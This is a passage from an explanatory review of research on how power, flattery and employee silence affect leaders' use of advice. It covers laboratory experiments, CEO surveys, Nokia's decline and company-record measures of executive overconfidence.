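People who had recalled lacking power paid more attention to the better adviser, but those who had recalled having power did not. Tost and colleagues suggested that experts threaten powerful people's standing, so powerful people compete with them instead of learning from them. In the body-weight experiment, participants who had recalled having power reported feeling more competitive, mainly when their adviser was an expert. However, they reported their feelings after giving their final estimates, so some may have felt competitive and confident because they had just rejected an expert's advice.

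The fourth experiment tested competition more directly. All 202 participants recalled having power. The researchers told some of them they would later compete with their expert adviser, and others that they would cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored the expert in 39 per cent of judgements, compared with 15 per cent for those who expected to cooperate. This suggests that a leader may listen better to an expert who is clearly on the same side. But the experiment had no group that recalled lacking power, so it cannot show whether cooperation matters more to powerful people than to anyone else.

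The effects in the 2012 paper are also much larger than those See and colleagues found. In its coin experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.14 for people who had recalled having power and 0.63 for those who had recalled lacking it. This gap is more than five times the one in See and colleagues' coin experiment, which used a similar writing task. Large effects are not evidence of misconduct, and the difference may arise because Tost and colleagues tested students and paid them for accuracy, whereas See and colleagues recruited adults online. See and colleagues did not test expert advice, but their results are still the safer guide to how much power matters.

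### Leaders who talk too much

A leader can also lose information by not giving advisers a chance to speak. Tost, Gino and Larrick tested this in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, using teams whose members had to pool what they knew. In the first of their three studies, 20 teams of students did a computer simulation of an Everest expedition. The day before the exercise, half of the team leaders wrote about a time when they had power, then read their instructions.

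Team members estimated that leaders who had recalled having power did 33 per cent of the talking, against 19 per cent for the other leaders. They also found these leaders less open to ideas. Teams whose leaders had recalled having power reached 59 per cent of their goals, while the other teams reached 76 per cent.

In the second study, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Each member had some clues that the others lacked, so a team was unlikely to find the culprit unless everyone spoke. In some teams, one member wore a name tag reading "LEADER". Of the teams whose leader had recalled having power, 3 of 12 found the culprit, compared with 9 of 12 whose leader had written about shopping. In teams without a named leader, recalling power made little difference. Members rated people who had recalled power as slightly more autocratic whether or not they had the title, but those people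 talked more only if they had it. Tost and colleagues inferred that the other members deferred to the title.

Their third study suggested a simple remedy. Teams of four had to choose a chief financial officer, again from information spread among the members. Some leaders read a note saying that each member had something unique to contribute. Without the note, none of the nine teams whose leader had recalled having power chose the best candidate, compared with five of the nine whose leader had not. With the note, about half of the teams chose correctly, whether or not their leader had recalled having power.

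These results are striking, but they come from very few teams, and the evidence that the reminder changed the effect of power was weak (*p* = 0.08). Members estimated the leaders' speaking time afterwards, when they already knew how the discussion had gone, and nobody recorded the actual time. The tasks also suited open discussion because no leader had the answer. Tost and colleagues accept that a commanding leader might do better in an emergency, or with far more expertise than the rest of the team.

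If the effect is real, it adds to the yes-men problem. Even subordinates who don't want to please anyone may never report what they know. The leader then has no report to correct and can easily mistake the silence for agreement.

### Whether recalling power works

Most of these experiments use a few minutes of writing to make people feel powerful, a method with a mixed record. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated ten psychology experiments with about 3,000 students at 20 sites. They did not reproduce an earlier finding that people who had recalled having power were worse at taking another person's perspective. This replication did not involve advice, so it does not refute See and colleagues, but it is a reason to be less confident in experiments that rely on the writing task.

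Participants in experiments on power may guess what the researchers want. Someone who has just written about being in charge and is then offered advice on an estimate may act the way they think powerful people are supposed to behave. Khademi and colleagues raised this problem in *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021). Tost and colleagues tried to avoid it by presenting the writing and estimation tasks as unrelated studies.

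The usual checks on the method are limited. See and colleagues asked participants how powerful the situation they had written about had made them feel, and the 2012 paper used a similar question. The answers confirm that people wrote about the right sort of event, but not that anyone felt powerful a few minutes later while estimating tuition fees. The 2013 paper has better evidence because its leaders rated how much power they felt during the team exercise.

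A role with real control over someone else's pay or tasks is closer to what a manager has. But a role also changes what other people expect, as the leader's name tag did in the murder mystery, which makes it harder to separate the effects of feeling powerful from those of holding a position. The distinction may not matter much for a chief executive, since the two usually come together.

### Responsibility and flattery

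Powerful people can still be open to advice. Other psychologists have found that people who think of their power as a responsibility take more advice than people who think of it as an opportunity. This finding may help explain why some powerful people listen well, and gives boards something to look for when they choose a chief executive. It is less useful for judging the leaders of technology companies from outside, because they can easily talk about responsibility in public without thinking of their power that way.

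Leaders may also avoid taking advice because they fear looking weak. In See and colleagues' field survey, coworkers were much more likely to call someone a good leader if they thought the person took advice (a correlation of 0.57). The same coworkers gave both ratings, so how much they liked the person probably explains part of the correlation, but the survey does not support the idea that taking advice damages a leader's reputation.

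Falling for flattery can damage a leader's reputation. In *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), Rogers, Sezer and Klein found that observers tend to see leaders who fall for flattery as naive. A founder who promotes an obvious flatterer may therefore lose the respect of other employees, including those whose honest advice would be most useful. These experiments concern how others see the leader and do not show that flattery worsens the leader's strategic judgement. That effect is harder to test in a laboratory because the flatterer and the leader usually have a long relationship.

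### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If leaders underuse advice and quieten their teams, one answer is to make disagreement part of the procedure. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. In devil's advocacy, some members make a recommendation and others attack it. In dialectical inquiry, the opposing side must also build a rival plan from contrary assumptions before the two sides debate. In the consensus method, everyone discusses the problem freely until they agree.

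Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups, with dialectical inquiry doing best on assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A leader who judges meetings by how people feel afterwards would therefore tend to choose the least effective method. When Schweiger and Sandberg repeated the comparison with Paula Rechner in 1989, using middle and upper-middle managers, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry again led to better decisions than consensus.

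Assigned criticism may be a poor substitute for sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who sincerely disagreed with the group to several kinds of assigned devil's advocate, including one who held the opinion they were told to argue. The sincere dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the assigned advocates did. People may discount an argument when they know the speaker was required to make it.

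This result fits Che and Kartik's persuasion motive. A devil's advocate who privately agrees with the leader lacks that motive and may stop looking for evidence once the objections sound respectable. Chief executives can easily appoint a devil's advocate, but they cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely, so they have to hire and keep people who already disagree with them.

Sincere dissenters, however, take a greater personal risk than assigned critics. An employee who keeps opposing a founder's favourite project may lose a promotion, whereas an assigned critic can say that the objections came with the job. In these short experiments, no group member had power over the others' careers, so the results cannot show whether sincere dissent would keep its advantage in a company where dissenters face that risk. If it would not, an assigned critic with a protected position may be the better choice,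 even if less persuasive.

### From students to founders

The participants in these experiments differ from the head of a technology company in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effects, most importantly in how they got their power. Researchers assigned power at random, so it carried no information about ability, and any extra confidence was unjustified. Founders usually gained theirs by building something successful, so some of their confidence is probably warranted, at least on questions like the ones they got right before. A founder who gives a safety researcher's estimate a weight of 0.2 may be overconfident or may know more than the researcher.

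Past success is a less reliable guide when the question is new. Someone may be excellent at judging what customers want but have no special skill at estimating whether a model will deceive its users. Luck also plays a part in who becomes a famous founder, and those who took large risks and failed are no longer among the leaders. Confidence that a founder earned in one field can then lead them to discount advice about another, as unearned confidence did in See and colleagues' experiments.

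A writing task also cannot reproduce the experience of holding power for years, when subordinates agree with a leader every day and few people remind the leader of past mistakes. That experience could make the effect larger than in the laboratory, or it could reduce the effect if leaders have lost money by ignoring good advice and learned from it. The field survey is the only study here that measured power people held in real jobs, and it found a small effect. But its participants were 28 years old on average and had about seven people reporting to them, so their position was very different from that of Zuckerberg or Musk. Leaders that powerful are usually also very wealthy, and psychologists have studied wealth separately in experiments on social class.

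Real advice also differs from the advice in these experiments. A chief executive can question an adviser, ask for evidence and consult someone else, whereas participants saw one number from a stranger, always after committing to their own estimate. See and colleagues suggest that power might matter less if the advice came first, though they did not test this. Founders who have already stated their views publicly are closer to the participants in this respect, and they have more to lose by changing their minds.

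The experiments therefore give good reason to suspect that power makes leaders listen too little, but they cannot show how large the effect is in any particular founder. To measure it, a company could have its chief executive write down an estimate before each major decision, such as the number of months a project will take, and revise it after seeing the advisers' estimates. After enough projects, the company could compare the estimates with the outcomes to see how much weight the advice received and whether giving it more would have made the final estimates more accurate. This would work best for forecasts that come due within a year or two. Rare catastrophes, where a founder's misplaced confidence could do the most harm, would provide too few outcomes to learn from.

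## Surveys and interviews on flattery and silence inside companies

Researchers have used surveys and interviews to study ingratiation (flattery, voiced agreement and favours intended to win a superior's goodwill) and employee silence (withholding a concern or bad news from people who could act on it).

### Flattery and overconfidence

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied what flattery does to the chief executives who receive it. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the heads of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 of them (42 per cent) replied. They also wrote to 7,683 people in a position to flatter the chief executives who had replied. These were outside directors who shared a board with a chief executive, and senior managers the chief executive had talked to in the past year. Of these people, 3,135 (41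 per cent) replied.

Few people will admit to flattery, so Park and colleagues asked about small exaggerations. They asked how often in the past year respondents had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly overstated his or her insight on a strategic issue, and how often they had agreed with the chief executive on such an issue without completely sharing the opinion. The averages were 3.6 and 3.3 times. A chief executive who dealt with 20 such people would hear more than 70 inflated compliments a year about strategic insight alone.

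The chief executives' counts of the compliments they received closely matched the counts given by the people who complimented them. This supports the measure, but such close agreement is surprising, because both sides had to remember passing remarks from a whole year and only the flatterers knew which compliments were exaggerated.

Park and colleagues expected people to flatter chief executives of high social status, who can recommend others for directorships and other prestigious posts. They measured status by seats on company and non-profit boards, the standing of those companies, elite education and membership of exclusive clubs. They also expected flattery to make chief executives overconfident, and overconfident chief executives to be slower to change a failing strategy.

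The researchers measured overconfidence by asking chief executives to compare their own strategic judgement and leadership with those of their peers, on a scale that ended at "perhaps the best". They then subtracted the average rating that the other respondents gave the same person. They measured strategic change mainly from company accounts over the next two years, using shifts in debt, in the range of markets served, and in spending on advertising, research, equipment and overheads.

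For each link, the published results give a t-statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual minimum for statistical significance.

| Link | t-statistic | Standard error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher status than colleagues, on flattery received | 7.9 | 0.114 | 0.90 |
| Flattery received, on overconfidence | 9.5 | 0.049 | 0.46 |
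| Overconfidence combined with poor results, on strategic change | −9.0 | 0.071 | −0.64 |
| Strategic change, on later performance | 4.9 | 0.057 | 0.28 |

These coefficients are in the statistical model's own units, so the simple correlations give a better sense of size. Flattery had a correlation of 0.24 with overconfidence and −0.29 with strategic change. It therefore accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in overconfidence.

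Chief executives could also learn almost nothing about their ability from the flattery. Its correlation with the same colleagues' opinion of their judgement and leadership was −0.03. One manager, interviewed before the survey, had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager thought better industry conditions could have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that".

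Chief executives may believe such remarks because people spot flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else. Hearing similar praise from several people also makes it seem more widely shared than it is, like the double counting in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. Skilful flattery, such as a compliment disguised as a request for advice, had a stronger effect on strategic change at companies with poor results.

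Flattered chief executives did not hear less bad news, according to both their own answers and those of their colleagues. This suggests that flattery made them weigh the evidence badly but did not keep it from them. However, few of the people surveyed were subordinates. Most were managers and directors at other companies, who would rarely be the first to know that a product was failing, so bad news from lower down could still have failed to reach the chief executives.

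Park and colleagues also calculated that flattery could raise a chief executive's risk of dismissal by 64 per cent. This figure applies only to companies whose performance was already at least one standard deviation below average, and it assumes that flattery rises from the average to one standard deviation above it. The increase is relative, so a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, for example, would rise to 16.4 per cent. The calculation left out everyone who had lost or left the job within three years of the survey, so it does not measure the risk of quick dismissal.

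The threat of dismissal limits how long an overconfident chief executive can persist with a failing strategy. A founder who controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, does not face that limit. Flattery could still make him overconfident and lead him to persist with a failing strategy.

Causation could also run the other way, since vain chief executives may invite flattery. Park and colleagues' results held when they controlled for how overconfident 313 of the chief executives had been a year earlier, and when they separately controlled for signs of narcissism and a need for deference. But some other trait could both attract flattery and make a chief executive stick to a plan. The measure of overconfidence is also imperfect, because a chief executive who knows the company better than the people rating them may deserve the higher score.

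Technology founders also receive a great deal of public praise. In this survey, favourable press coverage was associated with less strategic change when results were poor, but the association disappeared once Park et al. controlled for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect other executives' opinions more than journalists'. A founder who distrusts the press may therefore still be vulnerable to praise from other founders.

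### Whom chief executives ask when results are poor

Leaders also influence what they hear by choosing whom to ask. In *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) surveyed the chief executives of 600 large American companies in January 1999 and used replies from 241. They asked how often each had sought strategic advice from senior managers at other companies in the past year, and from whom. They then checked the answers with the people named, 605 of whom replied and largely confirmed them.

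The chief executives had sought such advice an average of about nine times. Of these conversations, 74 per cent were with friends, 75 per cent were with people in the same industry, and 59 per cent were with people who had a similar professional background, such as finance or marketing.

Poor results had little effect on how often chief executives asked for advice, but led them to seek more of it from friends and from within their own industry. McDonald and Westphal measured results by the company's market value relative to its book value, compared with the rest of its industry. The coefficients imply that the chief executive of a company one standard deviation worse on this measure consulted friends about 11 per cent more often and other people about 10 per cent less often. For the average chief executive, this would raise friends' share of the conversations only from 74 to about 78 per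 cent. The same difference in results corresponds to about 31 per cent more advice from the same industry and about 19 per cent less from other industries.

McDonald and Westphal found that companies tended to change strategy less over the next two years when their chief executives got more advice from friends, and more when they got more advice from people who were not friends. The correlations with change in the range of products were −0.27 and 0.18, respectively. Among companies that were already doing badly, those whose chief executives relied on friends and people similar to themselves also tended to do worse three or four years later. They found no such effect after one or two years, which makes sense if new strategies take time to affect results.

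Their explanation is that poor results make chief executives doubt their strategy, so the executives seek reassurance from people who are likely to share their assumptions. But nobody recorded what the friends said. A chief executive in trouble might ask people in the same industry because they know most about the problem, and those people might reasonably advise patience.

The study also counted only moves into or out of product markets or countries as strategic change. A phone maker that abandoned its operating system, for example, would not have counted as changing strategy.

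Reverse causation is less of a problem here. McDonald and Westphal controlled for whom each chief executive had consulted earlier, and found that advice-seeking in one year did not predict company results in the next two years. In a later survey of 123 companies, they replicated five of the six links between poor results and whom chief executives chose as advisers.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) summarises a study in which chief executives facing poor results consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

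Governance may encourage leaders to consult people who are likely to disagree with them. *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) linked share ownership, performance-related pay and board monitoring to seeking more of this advice, and linked the advice to better company performance. Technology founders usually own many shares but often have weak boards, so it is unclear what the finding predicts for them.

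### Friends on the board

Friendship with directors can also bring a leader useful advice. For *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), Westphal surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors of American companies. Where chief executives had more friends on the board, directors gave them more advice on strategy and did not monitor them less. Companies whose directors gave more advice tended to perform better afterwards.

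Directors are in a different position from friends at other companies, which may explain why the findings about the two groups seem to conflict. Asking directors for help means admitting doubt to the people who may decide whether to replace the chief executive. McDonald and Westphal note that chief executives are often reluctant to do this, and that poor results do not make them consult outside directors more. Friendship can make the admission less risky. Directors also see the company's accounts and share legal responsibility for the company, so they have more reason than an outside friend to say that a strategy is failing.

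The usual definition of an independent director rules out employment and material business ties, but not friendship with the chief executive. Westphal's results suggest that excluding friends from the board could deprive a leader of good advice. The results do not show whether these directors would be willing to overrule or remove a founder, because that happens too rarely for a survey of ordinary board work to measure.

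### How far to trust the surveys

James Westphal is an author of all four of these American surveys. He also co-wrote seven of the fifteen studies that Bromiley and Rau list under chief executives' social ties. A single research group asking similar questions of similar companies could repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams.

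*Protecting Your Friends*, by Hadlock, Huang and colleagues, draws on an independent source, company career records. It found that division managers with connections to the chief executive were much more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Their departures were unrelated to their divisions' performance, even though they were relatively poor at rescuing a division in serious trouble. The protection was stronger at companies with weak governance. A connected manager is not necessarily a flatterer, but the results show why a subordinate would want the chief executive's goodwill.

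In both the 1999 and 2001 surveys, 58 per cent of the chief executives did not reply, which may have biased the results. Judging by public records, they ran similar companies to those who did, but such records cannot show whether chief executives who dislike criticism were less likely to answer questions about it. If they were, the surveys may understate the problem. Respondents may also have underreported their own flattery, although they had less reason to hide it from researchers than from the chief executive.

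The samples are also old. The chief executives answered before smartphones, private group chats or AI assistants, and most ran conventional industrial and service companies. Some of the measures suit technology founders badly, because a founder who left university early and joined no exclusive club may still be able to make someone's career. How much flattery affects such founders is therefore unknown.

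### Why employees stay silent

Leaders hear misleading praise when people flatter them and miss warnings when people stay silent. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, proposed that silence can become a habit across a whole company. In their account, it begins with senior managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, or that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralise decisions, provide few formal ways to raise concerns, and react badly to those they hear.

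Employees then compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. New employees may learn this from colleagues without seeing anyone punished. Morrison and Milliken expected such silence to be more common where top managers resemble one another and have worked together for a long time. That description fits some founders' inner circles, but the paper offers a theory without testing it.

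Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. About 85 per cent could recall at least one important concern they had not felt able to raise with their superiors. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued. Some feared punishment, while others thought speaking up would change nothing.

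These interviews are more useful for explaining silence than for measuring it. They cannot show how common it is, because 40 people are a small sample and anyone who has worked for a few years may remember keeping quiet once. A chief executive who never punishes bad news removes only one reason to withhold it. Employees may still worry about what their immediate manager or colleagues will think, or that speaking up will be wasted effort.

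Even moderate reluctance to pass on bad news can stop most of it from reaching the top of a large company. Suppose a warning must pass through four levels of management to reach the chief executive, and managers at each level pass on 70 per cent of the warnings they hear. Only 24 per cent of warnings would reach the chief executive, even though managers at every level could honestly say that they pass on most problems.

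### Fear at Nokia

The best-known technology example is Nokia, the Finnish company that sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. By 2013 it had agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines Nokia's decline between 2005 and 2010, drawing on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

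The study found that top and middle managers at Nokia were afraid of different things. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. They knew that Apple was a threat and that Nokia needed better software, but they worried that admitting weakness would alarm investors, suppliers and customers. So they pressed middle managers for quick results without telling them how serious the competition was.

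Nokia's middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of rival groups inside the company. They knew that Symbian, Nokia's operating system, was falling behind, and that new software would take longer than top managers wanted. But some had seen superiors shout at people who brought bad news, and they feared losing status, resources or their jobs. One recalled suggesting that a colleague challenge the top managers, but the colleague refused because he had a family and small children.

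Middle managers therefore promised more than they could deliver and left out problems. One interviewee described a supervisor who asked for data points on a chart to be moved to make progress look better, then presented the chart to senior executives. Others kept quiet because they thought telling top managers would not help.

Top managers came to believe that Nokia's software was in better shape than it was. Because middle managers kept promising results, top managers saw less reason to slow down or invest in a new operating system, and they put resources into new phone models for the near future. Some interviewees added that top managers knew too little about software to question the reports. Middle managers had not heard how worried top managers were, so they had less reason to risk speaking up.

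On this account, Nokia's leaders were misinformed partly because of their own behaviour. Better reporting procedures might have helped little while the people writing the reports were still afraid. Executives who could judge the software for themselves, or who talked directly to engineers, would have depended less on those reports.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Interviewees already knew that Nokia had failed, which makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Both groups also had a motive to excuse themselves, top managers by saying that nobody had told them and middle managers by saying that they had been too frightened to speak. Their accounts do fit together, which lends them some support.

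A single failed company also cannot show that fear causes failure. Apple succeeded during the same years, although Steve Jobs had a reputation for frightening its employees. This does not refute Vuori and Huy, because Jobs was closely involved in Apple's products and could see many problems for himself, but it suggests that fear does the most damage when leaders cannot check what they are told.

### Other explanations for Nokia's decline

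*Ringtone* (Doz and Wilson, 2017) traces many of Nokia's problems to decisions made before the iPhone existed. A reorganisation in 2004 left product groups competing for shared resources and weakened the top team. The company also developed software separately for different phones, and by 2009 it was using 57 incompatible versions of its operating system. Honest reports might have persuaded the leadership to replace those versions sooner, but they would not have made them compatible.

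In *The Curse of Agility*, Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021) blame Nokia's pursuit of flexibility, which led to repeated restructuring. This is hard to reconcile with the image of a company too rigid to change, but it fits better with Vuori and Huy's account, since employees who often change teams and superiors may have fewer people they trust with bad news.

Competition also changed in ways that no internal report could have prevented. Buyers began to choose phones for their apps, and developers wrote apps for the systems with the most users, so Apple's and Google's early leads tended to grow. Google also let other phone makers use its Android system without a licence fee. BlackBerry, Palm and Microsoft all lost ground in smartphones in the same period, and fear among middle managers is unlikely to explain all of their failures.

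Nokia still had choices. Samsung adopted Android and became the largest smartphone maker, whereas Nokia stayed with its own software until 2011 and then chose Microsoft's. If Nokia's leaders had known in 2008 how far behind Symbian was, they might have switched earlier, or they might still have rejected Android to avoid depending on Google. In the second case, their aims would explain the decision better than their information would. Progress reports and board minutes from those years could help settle the question.

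## Company records on overconfident chief executives

Researchers rarely see companies' internal papers, but listed American companies disclose their acquisitions and their chief executives' pay and trades in company shares. Economists and management scholars have used these records to infer which leaders are overconfident and what they do differently. Park and colleagues found that flattery may be one cause of overconfidence, but company records are better evidence of the effects of overconfidence than of its causes.

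### Holding stock options too long

The best-known measure of overconfidence is based on what chief executives do with their own money. Large American companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A typical option lasts ten years, and the executive can exercise it freely after about four. An executive with an option to buy a share at $100 makes $40 by exercising it and selling the share when the price is $140.

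Chief executives cannot sell their stock options or bet against the company's shares, and their pay, reputation and much of their wealth already depend on the company. A cautious executive should therefore exercise the options early and invest the profit elsewhere, whereas an outside investor would normally wait because the share price may rise further. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, proposed that executives who keep waiting overestimate how much the share price will rise under their leadership.

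In the version they used most, a chief executive counts as overconfident after holding an option into its final year when the share price is at least 40 per cent above the option's fixed purchase price. The median option held to the end was 253 per cent in profit at the start of its last year, so its holder could have bought shares for $100 for every $353 they were worth.

Executives may hold options for reasons other than overconfidence. Knowing good news that investors do not is an unlikely reason, because waiting should then be profitable. Malmendier and Tate found that executives who held highly profitable options past the fifth year did better than they would have in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only 46 per cent of the time. Laziness is also unlikely, because more than 68 per cent of those who held options to the final year had made other trades in their personal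 portfolios in the two years before. A taste for risk is harder to rule out, though it would not explain why these executives were also reluctant to pay for acquisitions with new shares.

The measure helps separate overconfidence from unusual aims. A chief executive who buys companies just to run a bigger business knows that the deals will hurt the share price, so has reason to sell early. One who holds on and loses money as a result has probably made an honest mistake.

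Different versions of the measure classify different chief executives as overconfident. In the records, 85 of 661 chief executives held an option to its final year, 58 of the 113 who had the chance repeatedly held profitable options past the fifth year, and 97 of 158 long-serving ones regularly bought extra shares. The last two measures had a correlation of only 0.06. All three also suit founders badly, since founders may keep shares for the voting rights.

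### Press coverage and signs of narcissism

For a second measure, Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, counted articles in five business publications that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic", and compared the total with the number using words such as "cautious", "steady" or "frugal". These words were so rare that a single journalist's choice of word could decide how a chief executive was classified. The average chief executive appeared in about nine articles a year, but in one using "confident" or "confidence" only about once every 12 years.

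In 55 per cent of the "confident" articles, the executive was the one expressing confidence, which is part of an executive's job. Journalists also tend to call a leader overconfident after a deal has failed, so Malmendier and Tate used only articles from before each executive's first acquisition. The press and option measures had a correlation of 0.1, so they may reflect rather different traits.

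Narcissism is a broader trait than overconfidence. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) uses a definition that combines a grandiose but fragile sense of self with a preoccupation with success and a demand for admiration. Narcissism can involve different aims as well as distorted beliefs, so a narcissistic leader may judge the odds of a deal correctly and still want it for the attention.

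Few chief executives would agree to a personality test, so Chatterjee and Hambrick, in *It's All about Me* (2007), used indirect signs of personality. These were the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and name in press releases, their use of "I" and "me" in interviews, and their pay relative to that of the company's second-highest-paid executive.

Each sign may have an innocent explanation. A publicity department may choose a large photograph because customers recognise the founder, and a chief executive asked about their childhood will say "I" a lot. High relative pay may reflect a weak board or an inexperienced deputy. Combining the signs helps because these explanations are unlikely to coincide in one person, although fame could still affect several signs. The pay measure would also be misleading for some founders, such as Zuckerberg, whose base salary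 of $1 a year would be counted as a sign of modesty.

### Spending whatever cash there is

In Malmendier and Tate's model, whether overconfident chief executives invest too much depends on where the money comes from. In an invented example, an investment of *I* million dollars brings back 20√*I* million. A chief executive who estimates returns correctly would invest 100 million, the point at which another dollar brings back exactly one dollar, and make a profit of 100 million. One who overestimates returns by 20 per cent would invest 144 million and make a profit of 96 million. Investing 44 per cent too much therefore reduces profit by only 4 per cent, so mild overconfidence can have little effect on profit.

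An overconfident chief executive may invest too much when the company has the cash. If the company has to sell new shares, the same executive will think investors are offering too little for them and will hold back. A leader who overrates the existing business more than the new project may even invest too little. Malmendier and Tate therefore predicted that overconfident leaders' investment would rise and fall with the company's cash flow. They found this pattern among 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, and it was strongest at companies that depended on selling shares to raise money.

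Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, repeated the test on 2,341 companies between 1997 and 2012. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 1.2 cents more investment under an overconfident chief executive than under others. The difference was 1.9 cents or more at companies with a low credit rating or none, and zero at those with a good rating. The amounts are small, but the pattern fits the model, since a company with good credit can borrow cheaply instead of selling shares.

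The largest technology companies have so much cash from existing businesses that their leaders rarely need to ask investors for money. The model implies that an overconfident leader of such a company would overinvest steadily, and that a test based on changes in cash flow would not detect it.

### More acquisitions, and worse ones

The acquisitions study covered 394 large companies, again between 1980 and 1994. Chief executives who held options to the final year made at least one sizeable acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the others. This is the source of the often-quoted figure that overconfidence raises the odds of an acquisition by 65 per cent. (Odds compare the years with a deal to the years without one, so the chance itself was about 55 per cent higher.)

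Investors liked these deals less. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 per cent relative to the market if the chief executive was overconfident, and by 0.12 per cent otherwise. By this measure, overconfident chief executives, about 11 per cent of the total, accounted for nearly half of the $4.39 billion that the buyers' shareholders lost on bids. But a three-day price change reflects investors' forecast of how a deal will turn out, which could be wrong.

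The option results could still reflect some unnoticed difference between companies, but the press measure, which has different weaknesses, produced a similar result. Chief executives whom journalists had described as confident had 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition in any given year, or 2.5 times after controls for education, age and job titles.

Overconfident leaders also seemed especially keen to buy companies in unrelated industries, and to buy when they had plenty of cash, as the theory predicts. These findings are less certain because the differences from other kinds of deal were not statistically significant.

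### Media praise and the price of a deal

Matthew Hayward and Donald Hambrick asked in 1997 whether hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence, makes chief executives overpay for acquisitions. A buyer normally pays a premium above the target's market price to gain control. In a sample of 106 large acquisitions, the premium was higher if the buyer had recently performed well, if the press had praised its chief executive, or if the chief executive's relative pay suggested self-importance. Each highly favourable article was associated with a premium about 4.8 percentage points higher, or $48 million for a target worth $1 billion.

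Good results and praise can persuade leaders that they have a talent for running companies, including ones they have never run. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, call such signals capability cues. A leader could reasonably learn something from them, but Hayward and Hambrick found that shareholders lost more when hubris and acquisition premiums were higher. That is hard to explain if the praised chief executives were better at choosing or improving companies.

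Hubris was more strongly linked to acquisition premiums when the chief executive also chaired the board and when more directors were company insiders. Other researchers have since found that a board made up mostly of outsiders reduces the effect of overconfidence on acquisitions, provided the board is not large. Incentive pay is less likely to help, because overconfident leaders already believe they are acting in shareholders' interests.

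The evidence on fame is mixed. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums for acquisitions, but larger ones when their company's results departed from the industry average. They may avoid expensive mistakes to protect their reputations until the company's results put those reputations at stake. Counting favourable articles is therefore a poor way to predict how a particular founder will behave.

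### Big wins and big losses in computing

Chatterjee and Hambrick's study bears more directly on technology leaders, because its 111 chief executives all ran computer hardware or software companies between 1992 and 2004. The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' results were further above and below the industry average, and their profits were more volatile. According to a summary by AMA, a management training organisation, the study measured narcissism first and outcomes in later years, so a bold strategy cannot by itself have produced the large photographs that counted as a sign of narcissism.

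On average, these companies performed no better or worse than the others. Chatterjee and Hambrick limited this conclusion to the industries they studied, where products change quickly and a gamble can pay off. A sample of 111 people is also too small to rule out a moderate difference. The period included the dot-com boom and crash, which would have exaggerated the wins and losses of risk-takers.

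### Later tests and failed replications

The option measure has become harder to use. In their 2015 review, Malmendier and Tate applied it to two newer databases and classified about 40 per cent of chief executives as overconfident, twice the share in their original sample. Options had become a much larger part of pay, which gave executives more opportunities to hold one too long. The classifications from the two databases should have matched, but the correlation between them was only 0.56.

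The investment finding held in the first database but not in the second, which covered only the years around the 2008 financial crisis. Malmendier and Tate suggest that every company's spending probably depended on its cash in those years. This is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

In a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Schat studied companies that repeatedly buy others and found no significant link between chief executives' overconfidence and premiums, unrelated acquisitions or market reactions. A student thesis is weak evidence, and serial acquirers may differ from other buyers. But many technology companies are serial acquirers, so the result is worth testing in a larger study.

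Company forecasts may be a better measure because researchers can check them against what happened. Clemens Otto found in 2014 that chief executives who held their options too long also tended to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American chief financial officers for a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's return. The true return fell within their range only 36 per cent of the time. Overestimating how precisely one can predict the market is a different kind of overconfidence from overestimating how well one can run a company, and a person can have either without the other.

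### The case for confident leaders

One reason boards might not avoid overconfident chief executives is that moderate overconfidence can benefit shareholders. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies want each company to take on every project whose expected return exceeds its cost, even if the project will probably fail. A chief executive whose career and savings depend on one company may turn such a project down. Moderate overconfidence can offset this excessive caution and bring the chief executive's decision closer to the one shareholders want.

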